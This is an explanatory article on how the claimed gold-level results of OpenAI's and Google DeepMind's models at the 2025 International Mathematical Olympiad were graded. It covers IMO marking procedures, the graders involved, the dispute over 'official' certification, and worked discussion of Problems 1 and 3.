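# How AI results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were verified

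## How the IMO marks proofs and what a gold-level score is

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition in which school students write proofs for six problems. Each country sends up to six students. In July 2025 the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its own unreleased language model had solved five of that year's six problems. That came to 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. OpenAI chose three former medallists to mark its model's proofs, and the IMO confirmed DeepMind's proofs.

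Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check mechanically. A person has to judge whether each step holds and decide how many points to deduct for any gaps. The meaning of a model's 35 points therefore depends on who graded its proofs and by what standard. The IMO has an elaborate procedure for grading students' proofs.

### The contest and its medals

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants work alone and in their own language, and may use pens, rulers and compasses but not books, calculators or computers. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7.

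After the marking is over, the Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, decides who receives gold, silver and bronze. It can give medals to more than half the contestants only if two thirds of its members agree, and the numbers of golds, silvers and bronzes have to be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. The scores needed for medals therefore vary with the difficulty of the papers. According to the IMO's *Results*, the gold threshold was 24 in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and no year since 1995 has had a higher one. In 2026 it was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

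A gold-level score is a total at or above that year's threshold for a gold medal. Only students entered by a country can win the medal itself.

### Coordination

The IMO calls its marking process coordination. The host country provides a chief coordinator and, for each of the six problems, a problem captain with a group of coordinators who mark that problem for every country. Each country's team leader, the adult responsible for its students, argues for their marks.

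Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, coordinated one problem in 2024 and another in 2025. He described both experiences in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a blog post written under the name vEnhance (2025). The coordinators first try the problem themselves, then meet to compare the solutions they can think of and write a marking scheme, a confidential list of the points given for partial progress. The Jury approves the scheme before the contest begins, so the coordinators have to write it before seeing any student's script. Chen counts this among the hardest parts of the job.

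In 2024 his group was lucky with its problem, which concerned a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The coordinators proved that every optimal strategy had to fit one narrow pattern, so they knew in advance nearly everything a correct script could contain. Even so, the first draft of the marking scheme took them most of a day. It had items labelled A to K, but only two, worth a point each, mattered for almost all the scripts, and most students scored 0, 1 or 7.

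After the exam, the coordinators and leaders read the scripts separately. They have little time, especially for problems from the second day. In 2024, Chen received his scripts in the afternoon and read from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m. before the meetings started the next morning. Students write in their own languages, and the leaders translate where necessary.

Two coordinators then meet a country's representatives, normally the leader and the deputy, to agree a score for each student. The leader makes the best honest case for the script, while the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. Chen found the meetings friendlier than in the standing joke, which casts leaders as defence attorneys and coordinators as prosecutors. Disputes that the two sides cannot settle go to the Jury, but none did in 2024.

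An IMO score comes from two independent readings, one of them by someone with every reason to look for credit, followed by a discussion in which the coordinators know how they have treated similar scripts from other countries. The marking scheme is only one part of this process, and outsiders don't have it because the IMO treats its schemes as internal. Chen keeps his description of the items vague for that reason. An outside expert who marks an IMO proof therefore has to write their own scheme. This hardly matters for a complete proof or one with nothing of value in it, but the score for anything in between is not strictly comparable with a student's.

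### Problem 3 in 2025

Chen's problem in 2025 is a good example of "in between." A function f from the positive integers to the positive integers is "bonza" if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for all positive integers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest real number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n. The answer is 4.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) summarises the proof from Chen's own solution. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying prime numbers then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, in which case the bound is easy, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, every value of f is a power of 2, and setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. For even n, the largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest power of 2 that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n. For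 odd n, f(n) is 1. The last step constructs a bonza function for which f(n) = 4n at some n, which rules out any smaller c.

Nearly all the correct solutions passed through these milestones, and Chen thought that the coordinators had given them reasonable weights. But the group had also spent a long time arguing about a deduction that, as far as he knows, never came up, and it had not prepared for several things that did:

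- Some students proved that f(p) = 1 for large primes p only on an extra assumption, for instance that f already takes the value 1 at some number greater than 1.
- Some made a small, fixable slip in counting powers of 2 and so arrived at a value of c that was too low.
- Some gave a construction that worked everywhere except at one point, where they had f(2) = 8. Four times the power of 2 in n does give 8 when n = 2, but f(2) has to divide 2², which is 4.

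These near misses are awkward to mark. A student whose only error is the value of f(2) clearly understands the problem, yet the function in the script is not bonza. Convention decides whether the student loses one point or more, and a marker with a single script could defend several answers. The IMO's marking is fair because all the coordinators on the problem apply the same convention. The 2025 convention was harsh, and several times Chen had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that the scheme really was that strict.

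Chen thought Problem 3 was the cleanest of the six to coordinate that year, while most of the others "had a really rough time".

In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a post by one of the 2025 coordinators, a reader pointed out that a clean proof along the expected lines is quick and easy to mark. The IMO's marking procedures matter more when a proof is messy, unusual or has a gap, because the markers then have to establish whether it works at all and agree on how many points to deduct. If a model that is said to have solved five problems completely wrote clean proofs of the expected kind, any competent reader should give each of them 7 points.

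### The scores in 2025

In most years a student could reach gold with a mixture of full solutions and partial credit. In 2025 the threshold was 35 points, the score for solving five problems and getting nothing on the sixth. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists three of the six British contestants with exactly that result, five 7s and a 0.

The official table lists 630 contestants from 110 countries, with 72 gold, 104 silver and 145 bronze medals. A figure of 67 golds circulated online on the day of the closing ceremony, but the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV had reported the official count of 72 before the ceremony, in *Strong medal finish puts Vietnam 9th at International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* places the contestants with 35 points joint 27th, so 26 students scored higher and the other 46 gold medallists scored exactly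 35. Chen's own count of contestants with 35 points was 45.

The size of that tie explains why there were so many golds. If half of 630 contestants receive medals in the ratio 1:2:3, about 52 of the medals should be gold. The Jury's threshold of 35 gave 72 golds, while a threshold of 36 would have given only 26.

The tie came from the choice of problems. Chen rates olympiad problems on the MOHS difficulty scale, where Epoch AI describes a 30 as medium-hard, a 40 as hard and a 50 as "brutal". In 2025 he gave Problem 1 a 5, Problems 4 and 5 a 15 each, Problem 2 a 20, Problem 3 a 25 and Problem 6 a 50. The IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Epoch AI found only one other contest since 2000 in which at least five problems were rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems rated 50.

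Problem 3 is normally one of the hardest, but the Jury seems to have misjudged its difficulty in 2025. Chen considers himself lucky to solve a Problem 3 within four and a half hours. He wrote a complete solution to this one within an hour of waking up, and knew then that the medal thresholds would be high. By his account, the students ranked 9th to 90th all essentially solved five problems.

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Some arrangements use far fewer tiles than the obvious guess of 4048, but they are hard to find, and proving that one of them is the best possible is harder still. According to Epoch AI, no language model had even found the right number as of August 2025.

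Epoch AI concluded that the contest showed little about progress in AI, because models had already solved problems as hard as the first five and the sixth was far too hard for them. It did credit the two companies' models with reliability because each had produced five proofs without a logical gap, a judgment that depends on how the proofs were marked.

In 2025, a contestant who solved five problems and scored nothing on the sixth had 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Losing one point on any of the five proofs, for a missing case or an unjustified step, would have lowered the total to 34, a silver score. The same 35 points would have cleared the 2026 threshold by six. So although the first five problems were not especially hard, the difference between gold and silver depended on strict, point-by-point marking. An outside marker checking the claims without the IMO's marking scheme is at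 the greatest disadvantage in this kind of marking.

### The 2024 precedent

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO and scored 28 points. That is silver level, one point below the gold threshold of 29.

Those systems worked in specialist formal languages. AlphaProof used Lean, in which a program can check each step of a proof. This left little room for disputes about partial credit. Four full solutions earned 7 points each and the other two problems earned none, for a total of 28. A marker doesn't have to judge whether a prose argument is convincing, but still has to check that the formal version of the problem matches the original.

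Ralph Furman thought the result was gold in all but name. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a thread that Andy Jiang (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum about two weeks before that year's contest, Furman argued that a student who had solved those four problems would surely have picked up at least one point on the other two. Joseph Myers, who went on to attend the 2025 contest, disagreed. He wrote that leaders are good at asking for points for something that vaguely resembles an item in the marking scheme, but coordinators are good at refusing them. On Problems 3 and 6 in particular, the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. AI researchers could argue for generous readings of their models' output in the same way, but this would not make the output worth more points.

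### The protocol that Myers and Buzzard described

Myers went on to say that a proper test of an AI system writing in prose would need its work to be marked by coordinators who had marked students' scripts on the same problem at the same IMO. The developers should not mark it themselves, and an independent expert would not be enough, because a score is comparable with students' scores only if it comes from the same marking scheme. Since the schemes are not public, he thought any company that wanted a real comparison should have approached the organisers some time earlier to arrange for coordinators to mark its proofs after the students'.

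Myers added that a model could make several attempts at a problem, provided that the model itself chooses what goes to the coordinators and that the total submitted is no longer than a human contestant might write. If people pick the best of a hundred attempts, they have done part of the work, because telling a valid proof from a merely plausible one is a large part of solving an olympiad problem, and a student has to do it alone. Without the length limit, a system could submit many arguments and leave the coordinators to find the good one.

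The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who won an IMO gold medal as a student, agreed in the same thread and set a stricter condition, that there should be one solution for each problem, marked by coordinators. He also pointed out that nobody knew which companies were going to try the problems, or which would keep quiet if their models did badly. If companies report only their successes, the field will look better than it is, even if the marking is perfect. Buzzard also complained that the attempts would take place in private, whereas science is supposed to be reproducible.

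Marking companies' proofs under this protocol would be a lot of extra work for the coordinators, who already read late into the night during the contest. The extra effort might make little difference for a clean and complete proof. But nobody can tell beforehand which proofs will be clean, and with a threshold of 35 points, all five had to be.

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation in 2025, and that there were no details of what "official IMO certification" of a model's result might consist of. The coordinator was also uneasy about transparency, noting that a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero. No rule required companies to publish their models' marks in the same way. The organisers invited a selection of AI companies to a fringe event, and those companies tested their models on the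 problems in private. As far as Myers knew, OpenAI was not among the companies that had agreed to cooperate with the IMO, and he did not think that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had marked its proofs.

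## OpenAI's result, marked by three former medallists

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025 in a series of posts on X by Alexander Wei, the researcher who led the project. Willison (2025) reproduced the main posts in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei wrote that an experimental reasoning model had solved Problems 1 to 5 within the students' time limits and without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, and a score became final only once all three agreed. The proofs earned 35 points in total. Wei also published the five proofs on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

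The model produced no proof for Problem 6. Noam Brown, another member of the team, gave its score there as 0 in a post that Lean users discussed in *openai claiming gold medal results*, a thread by Jiang (2025). The panel therefore had five proofs to mark and gave each full marks, so it never had to settle a partial score. With a total of 35, the model could not have lost a point on those five problems and still reached gold. One point on Problem 6 would have given it that margin. Marcus (2025) reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that 45 students earned one point for partial progress on the problem and another 10 earned between two and five.

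### The graders

In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that the team had read many of the model's attempts itself during testing, but "hired external former IMO medalists" to grade the IMO proofs. Wei also checked the proofs by hand before they went to the graders, because he was anxious to know how the model had done. Brown and Sheryl Hsu, the other two members of the core team, said that the proofs were beyond their ability to grade.

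Outsiders know very little else about the panel. The introduction to Scientific American's interview with Wei and Hsu, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), repeats only that three former medallists graded the proofs. In the announcement and the two interviews, Wei did not name the graders, say what OpenAI paid them, or describe a marking scheme. He also did not say whether the graders knew that a model had written the proofs, though the odd style would probably have told them. He left unclear whether the same three people marked all five problems and how far apart their marks were before they agreed.

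Former medallists vary widely in ability, since roughly half the contestants at each IMO win a medal. Any medallist should be able to recognise a complete solution to an olympiad problem, but cannot be expected to know what the coordinators decided about the other scripts.

Having three graders reduces the risk of overlooking an error. Suppose, for illustration, that each grader has a one-in-five chance of missing a gap in a proof. If they read separately and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But extra graders don't help if they all follow a different marking convention from the IMO's coordinators. For example, the coordinators might have agreed to deduct a point for an omission that olympiad solvers usually forgive, and all three former medallists could forgive it.

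For OpenAI's five proofs, readers have only the text and the final score. Another team that used a similar panel a year later published more detail. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of several models on the 2026 IMO problems, in which three past medallists reviewed audits written by a second model. The developers state their grading standard, which gives 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any step the argument depends on lacks a proof. They also archived every graded proof with its audit, so a reader who disputes a score can see how the team reached it.

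### The invitation that OpenAI declined

According to Brown, the IMO emailed OpenAI about two months before the contest to ask if it would take part in a formal version, with proofs written in Lean so that a computer could check them. OpenAI declined because the team was working on general reasoning in natural language and did not want Lean's constraints. Brown said nobody had ever approached OpenAI about a natural-language option.

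In the Sequoia Capital interview, Wei called Lean a valuable tool with limitations because, he said, people can tackle far more of the world's problems with informal reasoning than they could ever write out formally. The team wanted practice on work that is hard to check, such as proofs written in prose.

Critics thought OpenAI could have asked the IMO to help assess its model. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a collection of reactions to the two results, includes a message that one of these critics, Mikhail Samin, published from someone involved in the IMO's dealings with AI companies. This person expected that OpenAI could have joined the companies whose models the IMO helped to assess if it had expressed interest beforehand. The person supposed that, barring some major miscommunication, OpenAI had in effect chosen not to cooperate, "by default or otherwise".

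The two accounts are compatible. The IMO offered OpenAI only the Lean version, and nothing in Brown's account suggests that OpenAI asked for anything else. The company had decided to stay with prose, so it needed human markers, and without an arrangement with the IMO it had to find its own.

### Luong's objection

Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that nobody had marked OpenAI's proofs under the IMO's official guidelines, and argued that without such marking the company could not claim a gold medal. *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* (Jackson, 2025) reported the objection on 21 July. Luong was hardly neutral, since on the same day he co-wrote DeepMind's announcement of its own result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Others with no stake in DeepMind made much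 the same complaint. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a forum thread started by Asher (2025), Shreyas Srinivas pointed out that none of the IMO's organisers had vetted the proofs.

The objection matters because a single lost point would have meant a silver score, so small doubts about each proof can add up to a serious doubt about the medal. If each of the five proofs independently had a 95% chance of full marks under the official scheme, the chance of full marks on all five would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 90% per proof it would be about 59%, and at 87% about 50%. These figures are illustrative and not based on any measurement.

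The coordinators' judgments of the five proofs would probably not be independent, because one model wrote all five in the same style. Coordinators who objected to that style in one proof, or accepted it, might well do the same in the others. This makes all five being accepted more likely than multiplying the separate chances would indicate, though no more likely than a single proof being accepted. If each proof had a 90% chance, the chance for all five would be between 59% and 90%.

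One commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, was willing to believe that the model had performed at about the claimed level, even if fairer judges might have put it slightly below the gold threshold. The commenter did not point to a particular flaw.

OpenAI claimed full marks on five problems and none on the sixth, so Luong's objection is weaker here than it would be against a score that relied on partial credit, where it would be nearly decisive. Wei said in the podcast that the graders agreed on whether the solutions were correct, which a former medallist can judge without the IMO's marking scheme.

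Even a proof that looks complete can lose a point, because coordinators can decide that a certain step needs a written justification and deduct a point from every script that treats it as obvious. Evan Chen's account of the marking on Problem 3 shows that the 2025 coordinators were prepared to be strict. OpenAI's proofs therefore need to be checked both for correctness and for omissions that a strict marker would penalise.

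### What readers made of the proofs

On the day of the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* noted that nobody had yet confirmed the results independently. Jackson thought independent verification would be difficult until OpenAI released the model. Repeating the test would be difficult without the model, but graders need only the text of the proofs to mark them.

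OpenAI posted the proofs as the model had written them. Brown said that the team had considered asking ChatGPT to make them more readable, but published the originals for transparency. This was the right choice for verification, because a model that rewrites a proof may also repair a gap in it without anyone noticing. However, the originals are unpleasant to read. Some are five to ten pages long, and Wei himself called the style "a little atrocious". A commenter on LessWrong noticed that most of the sentences were grammatically incomplete, as if the writer cared only about the content and the logic. Davis and Marcus compared the proofs to an informal talk by a mathematician who is not very good at giving talks and keeps muttering that everything is on the right track.

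They nevertheless judged all five answers correct. They thought the exposition in OpenAI's answers to Problems 1, 2 and 4 was significantly worse than in DeepMind's. Davis is a well-qualified reader, having placed sixth in the USA Mathematical Olympiad as a schoolboy and later in the top five in the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. However, the post does not describe how closely he and Marcus checked each step.

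The contrast was greatest on Problem 2, a geometry problem. DeepMind's model gave the kind of Euclidean argument that the problem's setters presumably had in mind. OpenAI's model translated the diagram into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. That method is legitimate, but an algebraic proof of this length is tiring to mark, because one wrong sign can invalidate everything after it and the reader has no geometric picture to show that something has gone wrong. A later model took a similar analytic approach to the same problem, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The human expert who commented on that model's proofs complained of needless length, leftover traces of reasoning and typographical slips.

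In an online discussion, another reader went through the answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected each to get 7 points. The reader thought the proof of Problem 4 made no progress for a long stretch, but believed it contained a valid argument.

In the thread Jiang had opened on the Lean forum before the contest, one member found OpenAI's proofs unreadable and concluded that the score depended on how charitable the grader was. Jiang had skimmed some of them and thought they were efficient and clear, but had not checked them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Colin Fraser, who read both companies' proofs of one problem and found OpenAI's "impenetrable". Neither complaint cites a mistake in the mathematics.

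Davis and Marcus thought that coordinators should not take points off for the style, since the IMO surely gives full marks to plenty of scrappy scripts by students. In the thread that Asher started, Alex Meiburg said that some people had praised the writing as unambiguous, while others would deduct points from a student who wrote that way. Meiburg preferred it to the usual style of language models, which tend to write "by a standard result" exactly where a step is invalid.

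Two later marking guides, both written for AI graders, suggest how graders might treat the style of OpenAI's proofs. Under the guide in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the grader must ignore style, verbosity and unusual notation if the meaning is clear, and give no credit for a step that the writer probably intended but did not write down. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Luong's own team, gives full marks to a script that contains wrong attempts if it ends with a complete and correct proof. Neither guide is the IMO's scheme, but under rules like these the asides and repetition in OpenAI's proofs would lose no marks, and a clipped sentence would lose marks only if it skipped a step.

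When a student's solution is hard to follow, the team leader can show the coordinators where each step is. OpenAI's graders had to decipher and judge the proofs themselves unless Wei or his colleagues helped them, and Wei did not say whether they did.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also argues that, because the proofs were published, someone would probably have spotted anything that would have lost points. This is reasonable for outright errors, since OpenAI's claim had attracted a lot of attention and some hostility, and anyone who found a false step could have shown it publicly in a few lines. The argument is weaker for one-point deductions under the IMO's conventions, because a reader without the marking scheme cannot recognise them.

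None of the readers mentioned here found a gap in any of the five proofs. More than a year later, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still gives the score as 35 out of 42, and notes that former medallists, not the IMO, graded the proofs.

### What a marker has to check in Problem 1

Problem 1 is the easiest of the six for people, but Epoch AI thought it might be the most interesting for judging models, which tend to struggle with problems that need spatial intuition. It concerns the points (a, b) where a and b are positive integers and a + b ≤ n + 1, which form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0, so lines along the sides of the triangle are not sunny. For a given n ≥ 3, contestants had to find every k for which some set of n distinct lines, exactly k of them sunny, covers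 all the points. The answer is 0, 1 and 3.

A marker first needs to see that these three values are possible for every n. The diagonals x + y = 5, x + y = 6 and so on up to x + y = n + 1 are n − 3 lines, none of them sunny, and they leave a triangle with three points on each side. (When n = 3 there are no such diagonals, and the triangle is already that size.) Three more lines have to cover its six points:

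- For k = 0, use the diagonals x + y = 2, 3 and 4.
- For k = 1, replace x + y = 2, which covers only the point (1, 1), with the sunny line y = x.
- For k = 3, join each corner of the small triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side.

The harder part is to show that no other value of k works. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, does this by reducing every case to n = 3. When n ≥ 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The boundary contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that does not run along a side meets at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n points, which is less than 3n − 3 when n > 3.

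Deleting the line that runs along a side leaves a triangle of points one size smaller, which the other n − 1 lines have to cover. The deleted line was not sunny, so the number of sunny lines stays the same. Repeating this step reduces the problem to three lines and six points.

If one of the three lines runs along a side, three points remain for the other two lines. One of those lines must pass through two of the remaining points. Any two of them lie on a line parallel to a side, so that line is not sunny either, and k is 0 or 1. If none of the three lines runs along a side, each covers at most two points and therefore exactly two. Each corner must then be paired with the midpoint opposite, which makes all three lines sunny. So k = 2 is impossible.

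A script could contain the main idea and still lose a point in several places. The student might give examples only for n = 3, or assert without the boundary count that some line must run along a side. The exclusion of k = 2 is another likely place. A student who assumes that the one non-sunny line runs along a side will miss the line x = 2, which is also non-sunny but passes through the middle of the triangle. This case is easy to rule out, because the three points on x = 1 remain and two sunny lines can cover only two of them. But a script that omits it has a gap, and the deduction depends on the marking scheme.

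The reader who expected 7s for Problems 1, 4 and 5 thought that OpenAI's proof of Problem 1 was valid and that the model had solved it the way most people would, by reducing it to the small triangle. So someone who knows this solution can look for each step in the model's ten-word sentences without the IMO's help. The same reader had not gone through the proof of Problem 3.

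## Google DeepMind's result and what the IMO confirmed

Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday 21 July 2025, two days after OpenAI. Like OpenAI's model, DeepMind's advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had written prose solutions to Problems 1 to 5 and received 35 points. OpenAI had not claimed official grading, but Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" DeepMind's results, using the same criteria as for the students' solutions. Luong objected to OpenAI's claim because its proofs had never been marked this way.

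### What the IMO put its name to

The announcement includes a statement from Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO Board, which runs the IMO between contests. He confirmed that DeepMind had earned 35 of the 42 points and called this a gold medal score. He added that the IMO's graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

At the end of the page, after the acknowledgements, Luong and Lockhart wrote that the IMO had confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but that its review did not validate "our system, processes, or underlying model".

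Dolinar had made the same reservation two days earlier, in the IMO's closing-day statement of 19 July, saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not tell how much computing power a company had used, whether people had helped the model, or whether anyone could reproduce the result. It could, however, say that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it. A member of the Lean community's forum copied the statement's passages on AI into the thread that Jiang had opened before the contest. Press reports, including Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), also repeated the IMO's phrase that the companies had "privately tested" their models.

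In that last remark, on 19 July, Dolinar said only that a correct proof would count as correct, not that any company had one. The copied passages also don't mention coordinators marking AI companies' work. The confirmation of DeepMind's 35 points came in DeepMind's own announcement the following Monday.

### Checking a proof without checking how it was produced

DeepMind's claim of certification is mostly compatible with the IMO's caution, because the certification was about whether the proofs were correct, while the caution was about how they were produced.

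A marker can decide whether a proof is correct from the text alone. If, hypothetically, an engineer had repaired one line of a model's proof before submitting it, or the model had worked on the problem for a month, the proof would be just as valid, and a coordinator could not tell from reading it. So Dolinar could confirm DeepMind's answers on Monday without retracting anything he had said about methods on Saturday.

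The IMO confirmed only that DeepMind's proofs were correct. A student's 35 points also mean that the student wrote the proofs alone under exam conditions, because the IMO runs the exam and invigilators watch the contestants.

Luong and Lockhart also wrote in the announcement that the model had worked entirely in natural language, directly from the official problem statements and within the time limit. DeepMind is the only source for these claims, which is easy to miss because they appear close to Dolinar's confirmation, under a headline with the word "officially" in it. The description of the hints and worked solutions that DeepMind gave the model also comes only from DeepMind.

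Any competent reader could judge whether a proof is "complete and correct", the wording in the closing note, but a score of 35 points implies that coordinators applying the students' marking schemes would have deducted nothing from any of the five proofs. A complete and correct proof usually gets full marks. However, leaders queried the 2025 scheme for Problem 3 because it was so harsh, and a single deduction would have put the total below gold.

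Separating proofs from methods also does nothing to establish who marked DeepMind's answers, and there the accounts are much harder to reconcile.

### Who the graders were

Accounts from the time used different terms for the people who did the marking. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, announced the result in posts that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces. Reuters covered it in a report carried by GDN Online.

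| Source of the description | Who marked or certified the proofs |
|---|---|
| Luong and Lockhart, main text | "IMO coordinators" |
| Luong and Lockhart, closing note | "The IMO" |
| Dolinar | "IMO graders" |
| Hassabis | "IMO coordinators and experts" |
| Reuters, in GDN Online | "the committee" and "IMO judges" |

Some of this is loose wording. People at the IMO use "grader" and "coordinator" almost interchangeably, and a news agency cannot be expected to know the difference between the Board, the Jury and the coordinators. Hassabis's phrase "and experts" is harder to explain, because he did not say who these experts were or what they did that the coordinators had not done.

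In the acknowledgements, Luong and Lockhart thank 50 people by name as "our experts" for providing data and evaluations. They do not say whether any of the 50 read the IMO proofs. DeepMind would have been right to have them check the proofs before showing them to anyone else. But grades from experts DeepMind had recruited would be the same kind of evidence as grades from OpenAI's panel of former medallists, so it matters how much of the grading the coordinators did themselves.

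### From the meeting to the announcement

The companies cooperating with the IMO on the assessment of their models met its representatives in person on 16 July, according to Mikhail Samin, whose posts appear in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. So by then there was at least a plan for someone connected with the IMO to look at the results.

The Spanish newspaper El País reported in a March 2026 investigation that Dolinar sent an email on 17 July asking for volunteers, and that the coordinators refused. This is the most damaging fact for the claim of official grading, because the group that had the marking schemes and had been using them to grade the students did not take on the companies' proofs as part of its work.

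Although the coordinators refused as a group, some of the 91 may have privately agreed to help. In that case, DeepMind's claim that IMO coordinators had graded its proofs and the coordinators' claim that they had declined to do so could both be true.

Seyoon Ragavan, who helped to set and mark the problems that year, wrote in a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), that employees of an AI company brought laptops to graders at a dinner for the contestants, right after the closing ceremony on 19 July. They asked the graders to mark their model's solutions "then and there". One of the 2025 coordinators gave a similar account on the forum LessWrong, and supposed that the companies wanted to publish quickly.

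Ragavan did not name the company. It was not OpenAI, because the post calls it "another" company, separate from the one it says announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. It could have been DeepMind or any of the other companies testing models at the time, but neither account shows which.

The only evidence on whether DeepMind already had its marks by then is rumour. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a post on X by a user called Jasper, who wrote that DeepMind had reached gold on the Friday afternoon, the day before the ceremony, and was waiting for its marketing department. Jasper then added a correction, saying that someone at Google had described the results as "still being verified internally". If the first version is right, DeepMind had no reason to be looking for graders at a dinner on Saturday. The correction leaves open the possibility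 that it was looking for them, though "internally" suggests verification by DeepMind's own staff more than by the IMO's.

Joseph Myers was also at the closing party, where he spoke to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, about OpenAI's announcement. That day he wrote in Jiang's thread that he doubted the Board could meet in the next few days, because its members were travelling home. Dolinar's confirmation appeared two days later. Dolinar probably gave it on his own authority as president, unless the Board had settled the matter before leaving Australia or did so by email. Luong and Lockhart thank him personally for his support and endorsement, describing him as "from the IMO Board".

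### The dispute over "officially graded"

Ragavan calls any claim that an AI model's solutions were "officially graded" a misrepresentation "at best", arguing that asking a couple of individual coordinators to verify some proofs is very different from sending them through channels endorsed by all the responsible officials, including the leaders of problem setting and coordination. Ragavan also wanted someone outside the companies to set and publish the conditions of such tests.

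The disagreement is partly about the word "official". Most people would call a result official if the president of the IMO Board confirmed the score and allowed the company to publish his confirmation, and DeepMind had good reason to rely on him. Ragavan is asking whether the IMO's marking process produced the score, and the president's endorsement doesn't show that.

DeepMind claimed, more specifically, that the graders had used the same criteria as for the students. The coordinator on LessWrong gave reasons to doubt this. Coordinators normally decide marks using confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders, and discussion with other coordinators and the problem captains, who keep the marks consistent. A coordinator reading a proof on a laptop at a party might remember the marking scheme well but would have none of the rest.

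Not all of these omissions would have favoured a model. If anything, a proof is at a disadvantage when no leader argues for it. At the dinner, the company's employees could have argued for the proofs themselves, though without a leader's experience of what coordinators accept.

The marking scheme matters more, especially when a proof takes an unusual route, as DeepMind's answer to Problem 1 did. One reader found it less intuitive than OpenAI's more familiar solution, with the impossibility of exactly two sunny lines following from a more general result, but thought it would probably get full marks. Someone still has to work out how an unfamiliar argument matches the steps in the scheme, and in ordinary coordination a coordinator would consult colleagues about this.

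That discussion is the hardest part to replace, so one coordinator's opinion of a proof, however expert, is not quite equivalent to an IMO mark. According to vEnhance, Evan Chen had worked on Problem 3 from the start but read only about 100 of the 630 contestants' scripts, and the rest went to other tables. He knew how his own table had treated a slip, but he relied on the problem captain when leaders challenged the scheme.

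Each coordinator also works on only one problem, and DeepMind submitted solutions to five. Before the contest, Myers had asked for every proof to be marked by someone who had marked students' scripts on the same problem, which would have required at least five coordinators. If Ragavan's "couple of individual coordinators" is literally accurate, most of DeepMind's proofs went to people who had spent the week on a different problem. They would still be strong mathematicians who knew how the IMO marks, but the same was presumably true of OpenAI's three medallists.

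Chen's account provides little evidence about whether this happened. Writing ten days after the closing ceremony, he congratulated the AI researchers on their progress and discussed the "gold medal" claims, which he found more distracting than helpful. He did not mention marking any AI scripts, but DeepMind's solution to Problem 3 could have gone to another table or to the problem captain, in which case he would have had no reason to write about it.

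Ragavan and the coordinator on LessWrong complained about the process, but neither pointed to an error in DeepMind's proofs. Their complaint therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that the proofs are correct. Willison linked to both companies' solutions so that readers could compare them.

### The answer that would have scored zero

El País quoted one grader, an IMO coordinator, who would have given an AI answer to Problem 5 zero points. The newspaper did not name the company behind the answer, and there were many AI attempts at that problem in 2025 besides the two gold-level entries, so the remark cannot be tied to DeepMind or OpenAI.

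In this problem, two players, Alice and Bazza, take turns choosing non-negative numbers. Alice moves on the odd turns, and on turn n she must keep the sum of all the numbers so far at or below λn, where λ is a positive constant that both players know. Bazza moves on the even turns and must keep the sum of the squares at or below n. A player who has no legal move loses, and if the game never ends, nobody wins. Contestants had to find the values of λ for which each player can force a win.

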